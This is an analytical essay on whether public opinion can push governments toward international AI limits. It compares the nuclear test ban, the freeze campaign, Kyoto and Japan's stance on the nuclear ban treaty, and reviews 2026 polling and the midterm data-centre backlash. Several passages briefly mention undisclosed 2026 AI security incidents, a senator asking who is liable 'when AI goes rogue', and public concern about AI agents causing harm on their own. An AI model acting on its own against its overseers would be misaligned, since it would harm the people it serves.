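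The result suggests that security officials can't easily talk the public out of cooperating with China. But the experiment could not measure the effect of mentioning a race, because all participants read about one, including those who saw no article. The articles also differed in both speaker and argument, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Musk's name from the effect of his warning. The survey took place in 2018, when the public knew much less about AI.

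Later surveys have also mentioned China, mostly without randomly leaving it out for some respondents. In 2026, Change Research found a majority for stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead, similar to the majority it found in 2025. Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that a poll for a coalition of creative organisations found guardrails more popular than leading China. These polls show what people choose when China is mentioned, but not how much the mention changed their choice. America's New Majority Project came closer to testing this when it found that support for fast development rose 14 points after it warned respondents about China, but some of the rise could have come from people guessing what the pollster wanted.

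For their Institute for Family Studies report, Toscano and Stone asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with statements by well-known people, without naming the speakers. Sacks had argued that the government should help American companies win by removing red tape, and 35% of voters agreed while 21% disagreed. More voters, 44%, agreed with Republican Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against ordinary workers. Because the survey left out the names, it tested the arguments but not the effect of knowing who made them. To test that effect, researchers would have to show half of the respondents the same words with the speaker's name attached.

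In a separate experiment, Toscano and Stone randomly assigned a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked people whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Trump supported limiting state AI regulation, but Republicans nationally were fairly neutral on it, and those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed it.

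His position had evidently not made the policy popular among his own voters, though many may not have known his position. The Institute for Family Studies has campaigned against limiting state regulation, and Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people's reports of how they would vote are unreliable.

No published experiment seems to have tested how telling people that Trump opposes an international AI agreement changes their support for it. The nearest evidence comes from other subjects. Saunders reports that in an experiment by the political scientist Rachel Myrick, stressing the threat from China did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, and partisan cues about the threat drove them further apart. A president who attacked an AI agreement as a gift to China might therefore turn many Republicans against it while making it more popular among Democrats.

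### Values and peers

Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff argued in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017) that researchers had exaggerated leaders' power over public opinion. People may know little about the world, but they have general values, such as views on cooperation or the use of force, and they listen to people like themselves. In five survey experiments, cues from peers had at least as much effect as cues from political elites.

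The theory that people form political views partly by talking to their peers helps explain why so many Republicans want AI regulation although Trump has resisted it. A parent who worries about chatbots can come to support regulation by talking to other parents, without hearing the idea from a politician. Republicans have also heard conflicting messages from their own party, since Senator Josh Hawley criticises AI while Trump promotes it.

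The theory probably applies less well to the details of an agreement. Few people have friends with opinions on chip inspections, and someone who values both international cooperation and American strength could accept or reject the same treaty. Party leaders could therefore influence voters more on these details than on whether humans should control AI.

Leaders could also use that influence in favour of international AI rules. Saunders notes that Trump has reversed his positions on foreign policy, and that such reversals may not matter when people judge policies by their feelings about the politician. Zaller's theory suggests that if Trump announced an AI treaty with China, many Republicans who had opposed one would come to accept it. Kertzer and Zeitzoff's theory suggests that fewer would, especially if their friends still thought it was a bad deal.

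## When public pressure did and did not move arms control

American presidents have signed some international agreements that most voters wanted and refused others that were just as popular. Four cases suggest why: the nuclear test ban of 1963, the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Japan won't join. Kyoto raised the same worry about accepting limits that competitors might escape, although it isn't arms control.

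### Fallout and the test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific exploded with almost twice the expected force and spread radioactive dust over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made and tested the weapons, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, but its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

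Wittner recounts in *Looking Back* that Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1956, to campaign against nuclear testing. Stevenson lost the election, and the next year Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). Similar groups formed around the world.

President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about nuclear testing. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue, to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried more about how the country looked abroad. According to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, he warned Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" would not be worth the political losses. In August 1958, after the Soviet Union announced a halt, Eisenhower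 offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same.

These records are good evidence that public opinion influenced Eisenhower, but mainly opinion in other countries. Americans were less certain about ending nuclear tests. In April 1957, 64% told Gallup that the United States should stop testing if all other countries did. A year later, when the question didn't mention other countries, only 28% wanted to stop and 60% did not, according to figures collected by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in between, which probably frightened some people into changing their minds, but the wording must also have mattered.

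The halt lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. Talks on a permanent ban had stalled over inspections. American officials feared that the Soviets could pass off underground tests as earthquakes, and in early 1963 the two sides still disagreed on how many inspections to allow. The United States had been asking for eight to ten a year, though President John F. Kennedy would consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. U.S. Air Force analysts had made agreement harder by greatly overestimating how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

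Negotiators secured the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty by still allowing underground nuclear tests, because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Kennedy then needed the Senate's approval, and most of the public already supported the treaty. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) found a large majority in favor before the final talks began. In August, 61% told Gallup that the Senate should approve the treaty and 18% that it should not. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits Kennedy with convincing "a fearful public", but stopping opponents from frightening senators was harder.

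Kennedy formed a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely ran, and Cousins debated the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known critic, on television. Kennedy also bargained with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could have doomed the treaty by testifying against it. They accepted it once he had met their conditions on further testing and on monitoring the Soviets. When the debate opened in September, he agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

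An essay in The New York Review of Books doubted that public opinion alone could have produced the 1963 test ban treaty. It pointed instead to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and to Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Kennedy also hoped a ban would isolate China and slow its work on a bomb.

The timing supports these explanations. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the United States proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. American fears about fallout can't explain why he changed his mind, but they help explain why two presidents kept looking for a ban, why the one they got dealt with fallout, and why the Senate approved it so easily. Without the protests, there might have been no American proposal for Khrushchev to accept in 1963.

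A later treaty suggests how much the fear of fallout mattered. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 also covered underground tests, which most people never notice. In a 1997 poll for the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which supported the treaty, 70% wanted the Senate to approve it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Poll Shows Support for Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Remains Strong*. The Senate rejected it in October 1999. Days later, most respondents to a Pew Research Center (1999) survey said it was very important to know what presidential candidates had to say about the treaty. But only 49% were even aware of the vote, and only 21% had heard a lot about it, so senators had little to fear from the voters who had missed it.

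### The freeze

By the late 1970s, American peace groups were asking their government to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them in 1979 that most Americans would join them if they asked both countries to stop. This proposal became known as the nuclear freeze. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that, across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported the freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in 1982.

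People also acted on this view, which shows better than any poll how much it mattered to them. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. In June, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, freeze proposals were on the ballot in ten states and dozens of cities and counties, covering about a third of the national electorate, and passed in nine of the states. Churches, trade unions and the US Conference of Mayors endorsed the campaign. *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (Politics Outdoors, 2012) notes that the coalition ranged from radical pacifists to arms control experts who had lost their influence in government.

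President Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear build-up, fought the freeze campaign. His administration formed a group from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies, and sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. Reagan said foreign agents had helped start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. None of this noticeably reduced overall support for the freeze, so a president can't always talk the public out of a policy it likes.

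Reagan could still stop the nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in 1982 and passed one in 1983, but the Republican Senate voted it down. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 states. Many of his voters must have supported the freeze. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, which the Heritage Foundation published in opposition to the freeze the day after the 1982 referendums, argued that Americans had told pollsters for two decades that they opposed any agreement that left their country weaker or relied on the Soviets to police themselves. A voter could therefore want a freeze in principle and trust Reagan more than his opponent to negotiate one.

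Reagan's words changed much sooner than his policy. In April 1982, shortly after senators announced the first freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, he told Secretary of State George Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to Moscow and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. The remark is close to direct evidence that Reagan was anticipating public reaction, though "hotter" could also refer to relations with Moscow, which were very bad that autumn.

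European protesters had an earlier and more concrete effect. In November 1981, before the American campaign peaked, Reagan offered to cancel deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. A State Department official, Richard Burt, told an activist that the idea came from the protesters' banners, according to History News Network. The administration wanted to weaken their criticism. *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article in The New Leader at the time, predicted that American protest could likewise push the White House into talks on long-range weapons earlier than it wanted. Those talks opened in June 1982.

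But neither set of talks produced an agreement until after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. By then the freeze movement was shrinking and news coverage had dropped off. If American public pressure had been the main cause, agreements should have come when it was strongest. Gorbachev's arrival fits the timing much better. In 1987, he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate the missiles that Reagan had offered to give up in 1981.

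Wittner replies that the movement also influenced Gorbachev, who often met Western campaigners and said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. This deserves some weight, but Gorbachev also had a struggling economy to repair and good reason to flatter Western activists. Wittner goes too far in writing that the campaign secured its objectives, since the two countries never negotiated the freeze. There is a convincing case for the more modest claim that protest pushed Reagan into offers and promises that he could not easily take back when a Soviet leader accepted them.

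### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for developed countries. In April 2001, weeks after President George W. Bush rejected it, ABC News' *Poll* (2001) found that 61% of Americans thought the United States should join and 26% thought it should not. The question included an argument from each side, including that the treaty would harm the economy. Even among Republicans, a slight majority wanted to join.

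Voters seemed to care less than the Senate about the Kyoto Protocol's lack of limits for developing countries. In a 1998 University of Maryland survey, a majority favoured ratification even if developing countries did not cut emissions, and a majority would have accepted energy bills $25 a month higher, according to India Environment Portal's *US public says yes to Kyoto Protocol* (1998). Foreign policy professionals later underestimated this support, but the treaty was in trouble well before these polls were available.

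Before the Kyoto talks, some 65 senators sponsored the resolution that set the Senate's terms, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). Members of both parties then travelled to Kyoto with the American delegation, Byrd (1998) told the Senate in *Global Climate Change*. The negotiators therefore knew what the Senate demanded, but they did not secure it. President Bill Clinton chose not to ask for a vote, which also spared senators from having to defend a rejection.

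Supporters of the Kyoto Protocol had nothing like the freeze referendums to make senators nervous. Limits on emissions threatened fuel prices and industrial jobs immediately, while most of the benefits were decades away. Public support apparently held steady or even grew after Bush rejected the protocol. A later poll reported by GENI found that 73% wanted the country to take part. Bush did not change his position, and voters re-elected him in 2004. The protocol took effect in February 2005 without the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*. Other countries can go ahead with an agreement that Washington refuses, but Kyoto did not bind the country that was then the largest emitter.

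### Japan and the nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans countries from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use them. By December 2026 it had 75 members, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026). No nuclear-armed country has joined, and neither has Japan, the only country to have been attacked with atomic bombs.

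Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, tested how firmly Japanese people disagree with their government. In August 2019 they surveyed 1,333 people, who all read a short description of the treaty. One group of 260 then said whether Japan should join, and 75% said yes. Four other groups first read one argument against joining:

- The treaty might undermine the American "nuclear umbrella", the promise to protect Japan with nuclear weapons.
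- The treaty was a weak institution with no effective way to verify disarmament.
- The treaty might damage the older agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.
- Some 74% of people who had answered other questions similarly did not support the treaty. (The researchers had invented this figure and told participants so afterwards.)

Support stayed between 72% and 75% whichever argument people read. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, by Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, reports a parallel experiment with 1,219 Americans in which every argument reduced support. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis on the same data in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* and confirmed the results. The verification argument cut American support by 19 percentage points, the security argument by 17, the claim about other people's views by 10, and the argument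 about the older treaty by 8. The last two effects are small enough that chance could account for much of them.

When given no arguments, 72% of American women and 58% of American men supported the treaty, or about 65% overall. A fall of 17 or 19 points would turn that majority into a minority. The arguments reduced support for the treaty but hardly changed what Americans thought of nuclear weapons in general, which would suit a government that likes the treaty's aim but dislikes the treaty itself.

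The Japanese result has weaknesses. With about 270 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a change of five points, though probably not one of 17. The survey also began on August 9, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when support may have been unusually high and hard to change. Another poll that year, by the broadcaster NHK's research institute, found 66% support. Reading one paragraph is also a much weaker test than living through months of a government campaign.

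Even so, Japanese support is large and hard to dismiss, and it has not moved the government. Baron and colleagues suggested that the small number of undecided respondents might show that the treaty was highly salient, and concluded that Japan's leaders could not avoid the issue. But people can have a firm view and still vote on something else. In the survey, 72% of Liberal Democratic Party supporters favoured joining, yet the party opposes it and has led every government since.

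Japanese voters also value the American alliance, which the treaty would put at risk. Akiyama (2026), in *Talking Points*, describes a 2023 survey in which 67% considered nuclear disarmament a high priority for foreign policy, 87% called the alliance a critical pillar of security, and about as many thought the nuclear umbrella important. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Japan*, the country's present policies break the treaty's rule against assisting or encouraging banned activities. A prime minister who stays out of the treaty therefore goes against the majority who prioritize disarmament but sides with the majority who value the alliance.

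Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi relied on this conflict in November 2026, when he said that even observing the treaty's review conference "would send the wrong message" about deterrence (Jiji Press, *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference*, 2026). Three months earlier in Nagasaki, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called the treaty important and a possible path to a world without nuclear weapons (transcript, Prime Minister's Office of Japan). Japanese leaders, like Reagan in 1982, have expressed sympathy with the public more readily than they have changed policy.

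The treaty's supporters are well organised in some ways. Groups led by Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, collected nearly 3.5 million signatures, according to ICAN's *3.5 Million*. But the wider antinuclear movement has a long history of splits, and *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty* (Koike and Wang, 2023) connects them with its lack of influence. The movement also has few allies in power. When Nihon Hidankyo surveyed parliament, 117 members, about one in six, favoured joining the treaty, but nobody from the ruling party replied, according to Jiji Press's *117 Lawmakers Say Japan Should Join Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2026). Abroad, China, Russia and North Korea have kept their nuclear weapons, and the United States has pressed Japan to stay out of the treaty.

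### What the successes had that the failures lacked

| | Test ban | Freeze | Kyoto | Nuclear ban in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 61% to 73% | 72% | 61% | 66% to 75% |
| Salience | High: fallout, Cuban missile crisis | High until about 1983 | Little sign that it moved votes | Yearly commemorations, little sign that it moved votes |
| Organisers | SANE, then also the White House | Local groups, churches, unions | Environmental groups | Bomb survivors, peace groups |
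| Elites | Divided inside the government | Divided mostly by party | Senate united against the terms | Ruling party opposed, some other lawmakers in favour |
| Proposal | Workable without underground tests | Simple, but with disputes over checking | Detailed, but no limits for developing countries | Detailed, but in conflict with the nuclear umbrella |
| Rival states | Soviet Union agreed in 1963 | Soviet Union agreed to cuts under Gorbachev | Developing countries accepted no limits | Nuclear-armed neighbours stayed out |
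| Result | Treaty | No freeze, but new offers and later cuts | Never ratified | Japan has not joined |

The size of the public majority doesn't explain why some efforts succeeded and others failed. The same share of Americans supported joining Kyoto in April 2001 as supported Senate approval of the test ban in August 1963, but the United States ratified only the test ban. Japan has the largest majority in the table but has no treaty.

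Three other conditions were present in both cases where policy moved and weak or missing in the other two. First, people were afraid of something that could soon happen to their own families, and organisers turned that fear into years of visible activity. Second, influential people were divided, so a president who wanted an agreement could find respectable allies. Third, the rival government eventually became willing to sign. The rival's willingness seems to have determined when agreements were reached, while public pressure had more effect on what American leaders had already offered.

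Four cases can't prove that any of these conditions is necessary. The table has six questions about each case, and even yes-or-no answers could combine in 64 ways. The conditions also influence one another. The missile crisis both frightened voters and made Khrushchev more willing to negotiate, so we can't separate the two effects. It is also easy to call a proposal workable once it has worked. All four cases involve heavy public attention or support, so they leave out agreements that governments reached without much of either, such as the 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. If the freeze counts as a failure, which is a reasonable view, only one of the four cases is a success.

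### How AI compares

Many campaigners for AI limits have learned or rediscovered Forsberg's lesson and now ask for the United States and China to slow down together. The Gallup questions of 1957 and 1958 suggest this wording could matter a great deal to Americans. Opinion on AI also resembles Japanese opinion on nuclear weapons, because large majorities want both safety and the advantage that safety rules might put at risk.

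American support for an AI treaty would probably be less firm than Japanese support for the nuclear ban. Japan has commemorated Hiroshima and Nagasaki for eighty years, and AI has no equivalent. Americans were most likely to drop their support for the nuclear ban after reading that nobody could verify compliance, and opponents of an AI agreement would surely make the same argument. Support for the proposed ban on autonomous weapons may be firmer, since most Americans in the Maryland survey backed it even after reading the arguments against it.

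Verification is also harder for AI than it was for the test ban. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can detect, but a training run inside a data centre may leave none. Governments could copy the compromise of 1963 by limiting only what outsiders can see, such as the public release of dangerous models. This might prevent some harm, but companies could keep racing in private, much as the superpowers kept testing underground.

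The economic interests at stake in AI are closer to those in the Kyoto Protocol than to those in nuclear arms control. Governments owned the bombs, whereas limits on AI would fall on private companies with investors and millions of customers, including voters who use AI at work. But AI's makers are divided over limits. Edward Teller, the weapons scientists' most famous spokesman, opposed the test ban in 1963, while the heads of three leading AI companies have supported a coordinated slowdown. AI campaigners lack an ally like John Foster Dulles, a senior official who argues privately within the administration that refusing an agreement would harm the country more than signing one. They also haven't won anything like the nuclear freeze referendums, which showed politicians how many people in their own districts cared.

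China's position is hard to read from outside, as the Soviet Union's was. Khrushchev said publicly that inspectors would be spies. In his memoirs he wrote that he also kept them out because they would have discovered how weak his country was. If Chinese leaders think they are behind in AI, they may have the same reason to refuse inspections, even if they would like the race to slow down.

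## What could make international AI rules matter at elections

Opponents of data centres have won votes comparable to the nuclear freeze referendums, but campaigners for AI limits have not. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). Voters can come to care about an issue because of a frightening event, a cost to them, competition between parties or organised campaigning. Costs, party competition and organising all helped the opponents of data centres, but have given supporters of international AI rules little help.

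### When something goes wrong

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how accidents and natural disasters change what governments pay attention to. He described a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, with the harm concentrated in one place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time, so nobody can settle on a reassuring explanation before critics hear the news. Congress had been failing for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed one the next year.

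Events have little effect unless people are ready to use them. Birkland found that earthquakes helped scientists and engineers who already had proposals for reducing future earthquake damage. Hurricanes can be just as destructive, but no comparable group was ready to use them, and they led to less debate about prevention.

From July to September 2026, AI companies disclosed several security incidents involving their own models. These only partly fit Birkland's description, because although they were sudden and suggested that worse could follow, none seems to have injured anyone, and a company that discloses its own incident can prepare an explanation first. Some officials still reacted. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He also asked experts at a hearing "who is held liable when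 AI goes rogue?", according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

Public attitudes hardly changed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was also almost the same in September as in February, although different pollsters asked. But people who already wanted slower development could have started to care more about it, which neither question measured.

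No pollster seems to have published results for the same salience question from before and after the incidents, but the nearest comparison shows no large jump. In July, 2% of voters told Puck that AI was the most important issue facing the country. In October, 3% said the same of AI data centres in an NBC News poll, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The two questions differ too much to reveal a small change, and someone worried about rogue agents might not have chosen "data centres". Still, a rise like the one that followed the start of the Iran war would have been hard to miss.

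The incidents could also have made people care about something other than an international agreement. In the September survey, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone in the first group may want better policing or tighter export controls and see no need for the United States and China to slow down together.

### How attention fades

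A serious AI accident would probably attract far more attention, but perhaps not for long. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and activists worry about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, which is confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. As people gradually realise how much a solution would cost and whom it would hurt, many lose interest. The issue then gets only occasional attention, though more than before the cycle began, and agencies that the government created at the peak may survive.

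Downs thought this was most likely when a problem did not hurt most people day to day and many people benefited from its cause. Both conditions apply to the risk of losing control of advanced AI, which does no daily harm and comes from a technology that millions of people use.

Negotiations tend to last longer than public alarm. The test ban took five years, and an AI agreement with inspections could easily take as long. If governments began negotiating only after an accident, many voters would have lost interest before there was anything to sign. An accident would do much more to bring about an agreement if officials already had a draft, just as earthquakes helped engineers who already had proposals.

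### A cost people can see

Data centres became an election issue without any single event drawing attention to them. Levy notes in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026) that few people had heard of them two years before the midterms. By 2026, five large technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in one year. Developers looked for land in rural areas, where conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups both worried about water and farmland.

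Less than a year before the 2026 midterms, leaders of both parties were offering incentives to data centre developers, according to Elliott (2026), in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic*. By August, Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida were changing their position. In a University of Massachusetts survey that month, 65% of Americans, including 52% of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their community, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

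In an October survey that OpenAI paid TrueDot.ai to run, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, which 23% named as their main concern, while 15% named harm from AI. When the University of Massachusetts researchers let people explain their opposition in their own words, the environment came up most often, at 28%. Many opponents of data centres may also fear AI, but they could have voted against one for other reasons alone.

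People also objected more to data centres closer to home. Lundry describes a Stockton University survey in which New Jersey voters were evenly divided on data centres nationally, at 40% each, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town.

The local measures followed a similar pattern, with the side favouring restrictions averaging 79% in votes on a specific project but only 51% in votes on general procedures, such as adopting zoning rules. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on four decisions to rezone farmland for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% still voted to overturn all four decisions.

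Other counts of the local measures differ slightly. The Conversation cites 40 restrictive results out of 41, and Reason reports that opponents won 39 of 41. They probably counted different measures, and the difference hardly matters when the margins were so large.

### Did data centres change votes for Congress?

Local measures show what people think of data centres, but not whether the issue affects their choice of candidate. The answers to that question depend heavily on how pollsters ask it:

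| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
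| TrueDot.ai, whole sample | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

TrueDot.ai randomly split its sample into two groups. It asked one group how much data centres had influenced their vote, and first asked the other whether data centres had influenced it at all. The share reporting an influence was 24 points lower in the second group. Many people will apparently say an issue had some influence on their vote if a pollster assumes that it did. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the comparison is still useful because the groups were random.

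CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in its exit polls called data centres a major factor, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates.

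That conclusion is plausible, but the exit poll can't establish it. In the same poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. Suppose that 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans vote, all for their own party out of habit. Then 435 Democrats and 310 Republicans oppose data centres, so Democrats win 58% of the opponents' votes even though the issue hasn't changed anyone's vote.

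Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The message may have failed, Republicans may have adopted the same position, or candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try it. None of these studies compares otherwise similar candidates, so it is reasonable to believe that data centres moved some votes but not to say how many.

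### The Senate race in Ohio

Ohio offers better evidence that politicians feared voters' reactions. Republican Senator Jon Husted had backed a large tax break for data centres when he was a state politician. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, ran an advertisement calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". Brown had himself celebrated an Amazon data centre investment a decade earlier (Baidya 2026, *Ohio's U.S. candidates recalibrate stance on data centers*).

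Husted changed his position, saying that the state should stop awarding the tax break to new projects and that the industry had "earned that backlash". In the Senate, he proposed a bill to protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. In August, the Republican committee that helps elect senators reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in a memo. This case comes close to Knecht's standard for showing influence, because Husted had wanted a different policy and his party believed the issue was hurting him with voters.

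Brown won by about five points. CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed a data centre in their community voted for him, but he also led among independents, younger voters and people who thought the economy was bad. Brown had also attacked Husted's ties to a bribery scandal, and Associated Press' *Sherrod Brown flips Senate seat in Ohio for Democrats* (2026) points to tariffs and the effect of the Iran war on fuel prices. The two sides and their allies spent more than $500 million, so voters heard about all of this many times.

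### What governments did about data centres

Some officials acted before the election. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, halted data centre construction on state land, then told regulators in October to pause environmental permits, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). The US House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Husted's version failed in the Senate on September 30.

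Most of the action after the election consisted of promises. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count showing that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor favoured stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 favoured bans or moratoriums. OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked policymakers for clear rules. More cities moved to ban data centres.

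Democrats also won both chambers of Congress. Experts expected them to propose mandatory rules on data centres' electricity costs, pollution and disclosure (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). In July, few members of Congress supported a national moratorium on data centre construction (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). By mid-November, Hawley was urging fellow Republicans to pass a moratorium before they lost their majority, and Senator Bernie Sanders said Democrats had "no more excuses". Congress had apparently not passed one by early December, and Trump, who still defends data centres, could veto it if it did.

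### When parties compete

In 1996 the political scientist John Petrocik argued that candidates prefer to campaign on issues their party has a reputation for handling well. He called this reputation "issue ownership". Few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Neither party therefore has an obvious reason to raise the subject, although either could try to build a reputation for handling it well.

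Democrats seem to have done this with data centres. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. In an exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power had an interest in that result, so the exact margin may be unreliable.

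Party competition can also change policy without changing votes. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, at first opposed any moratorium. His Republican opponent supported one and attacked him over it, and Crowley came to support one too. Once both candidates agreed, neither was likely to lose votes over the issue. Crowley won, and a researcher looking only for lost votes would conclude that the issue hadn't mattered, even though it had changed his position.

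No comparable competition has developed over AI diplomacy. The most ambitious proposal on advanced AI in Congress is a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In September, 68% of voters supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill had apparently not reached a vote in either chamber by early December. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

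The 68% probably overstates how many people prefer a pause to other limits. When Quinnipiac gave Americans four options for the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A candidate might therefore gain more from promising a negotiated slowdown than from endorsing the bill. The bill also couldn't bind laboratories in China, so candidates who endorsed it would still have to explain what they would ask of other countries.

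### Organisation, and allies inside government

Organisations can keep public attention on an issue after news coverage fades. When residents collect signatures against a data centre, they learn who agrees with them, and elected officials learn how many people object. Campaigners for international AI rules could do the same. Ten of the 47 local measures were non-binding advisory votes, and towns could hold similar votes on an AI agreement with China, as many did on the nuclear freeze.

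Organisers are more likely to succeed if some officials have their own reasons to help. In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years by threatening to withhold part of a $500 million federal fund. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues write in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that many had seen the provision as a victory for AI companies.

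The Senate's decision matched public opinion. In an April 2025 survey by Eichen and colleagues, 58% of Americans wanted strict AI regulation, as did 54% of Republicans. But voters may not have caused the decision. State legislators, attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the provision, and they had their own powers to protect. Senators could also please these officials without designing any AI rules, since removing the provision left existing law unchanged.

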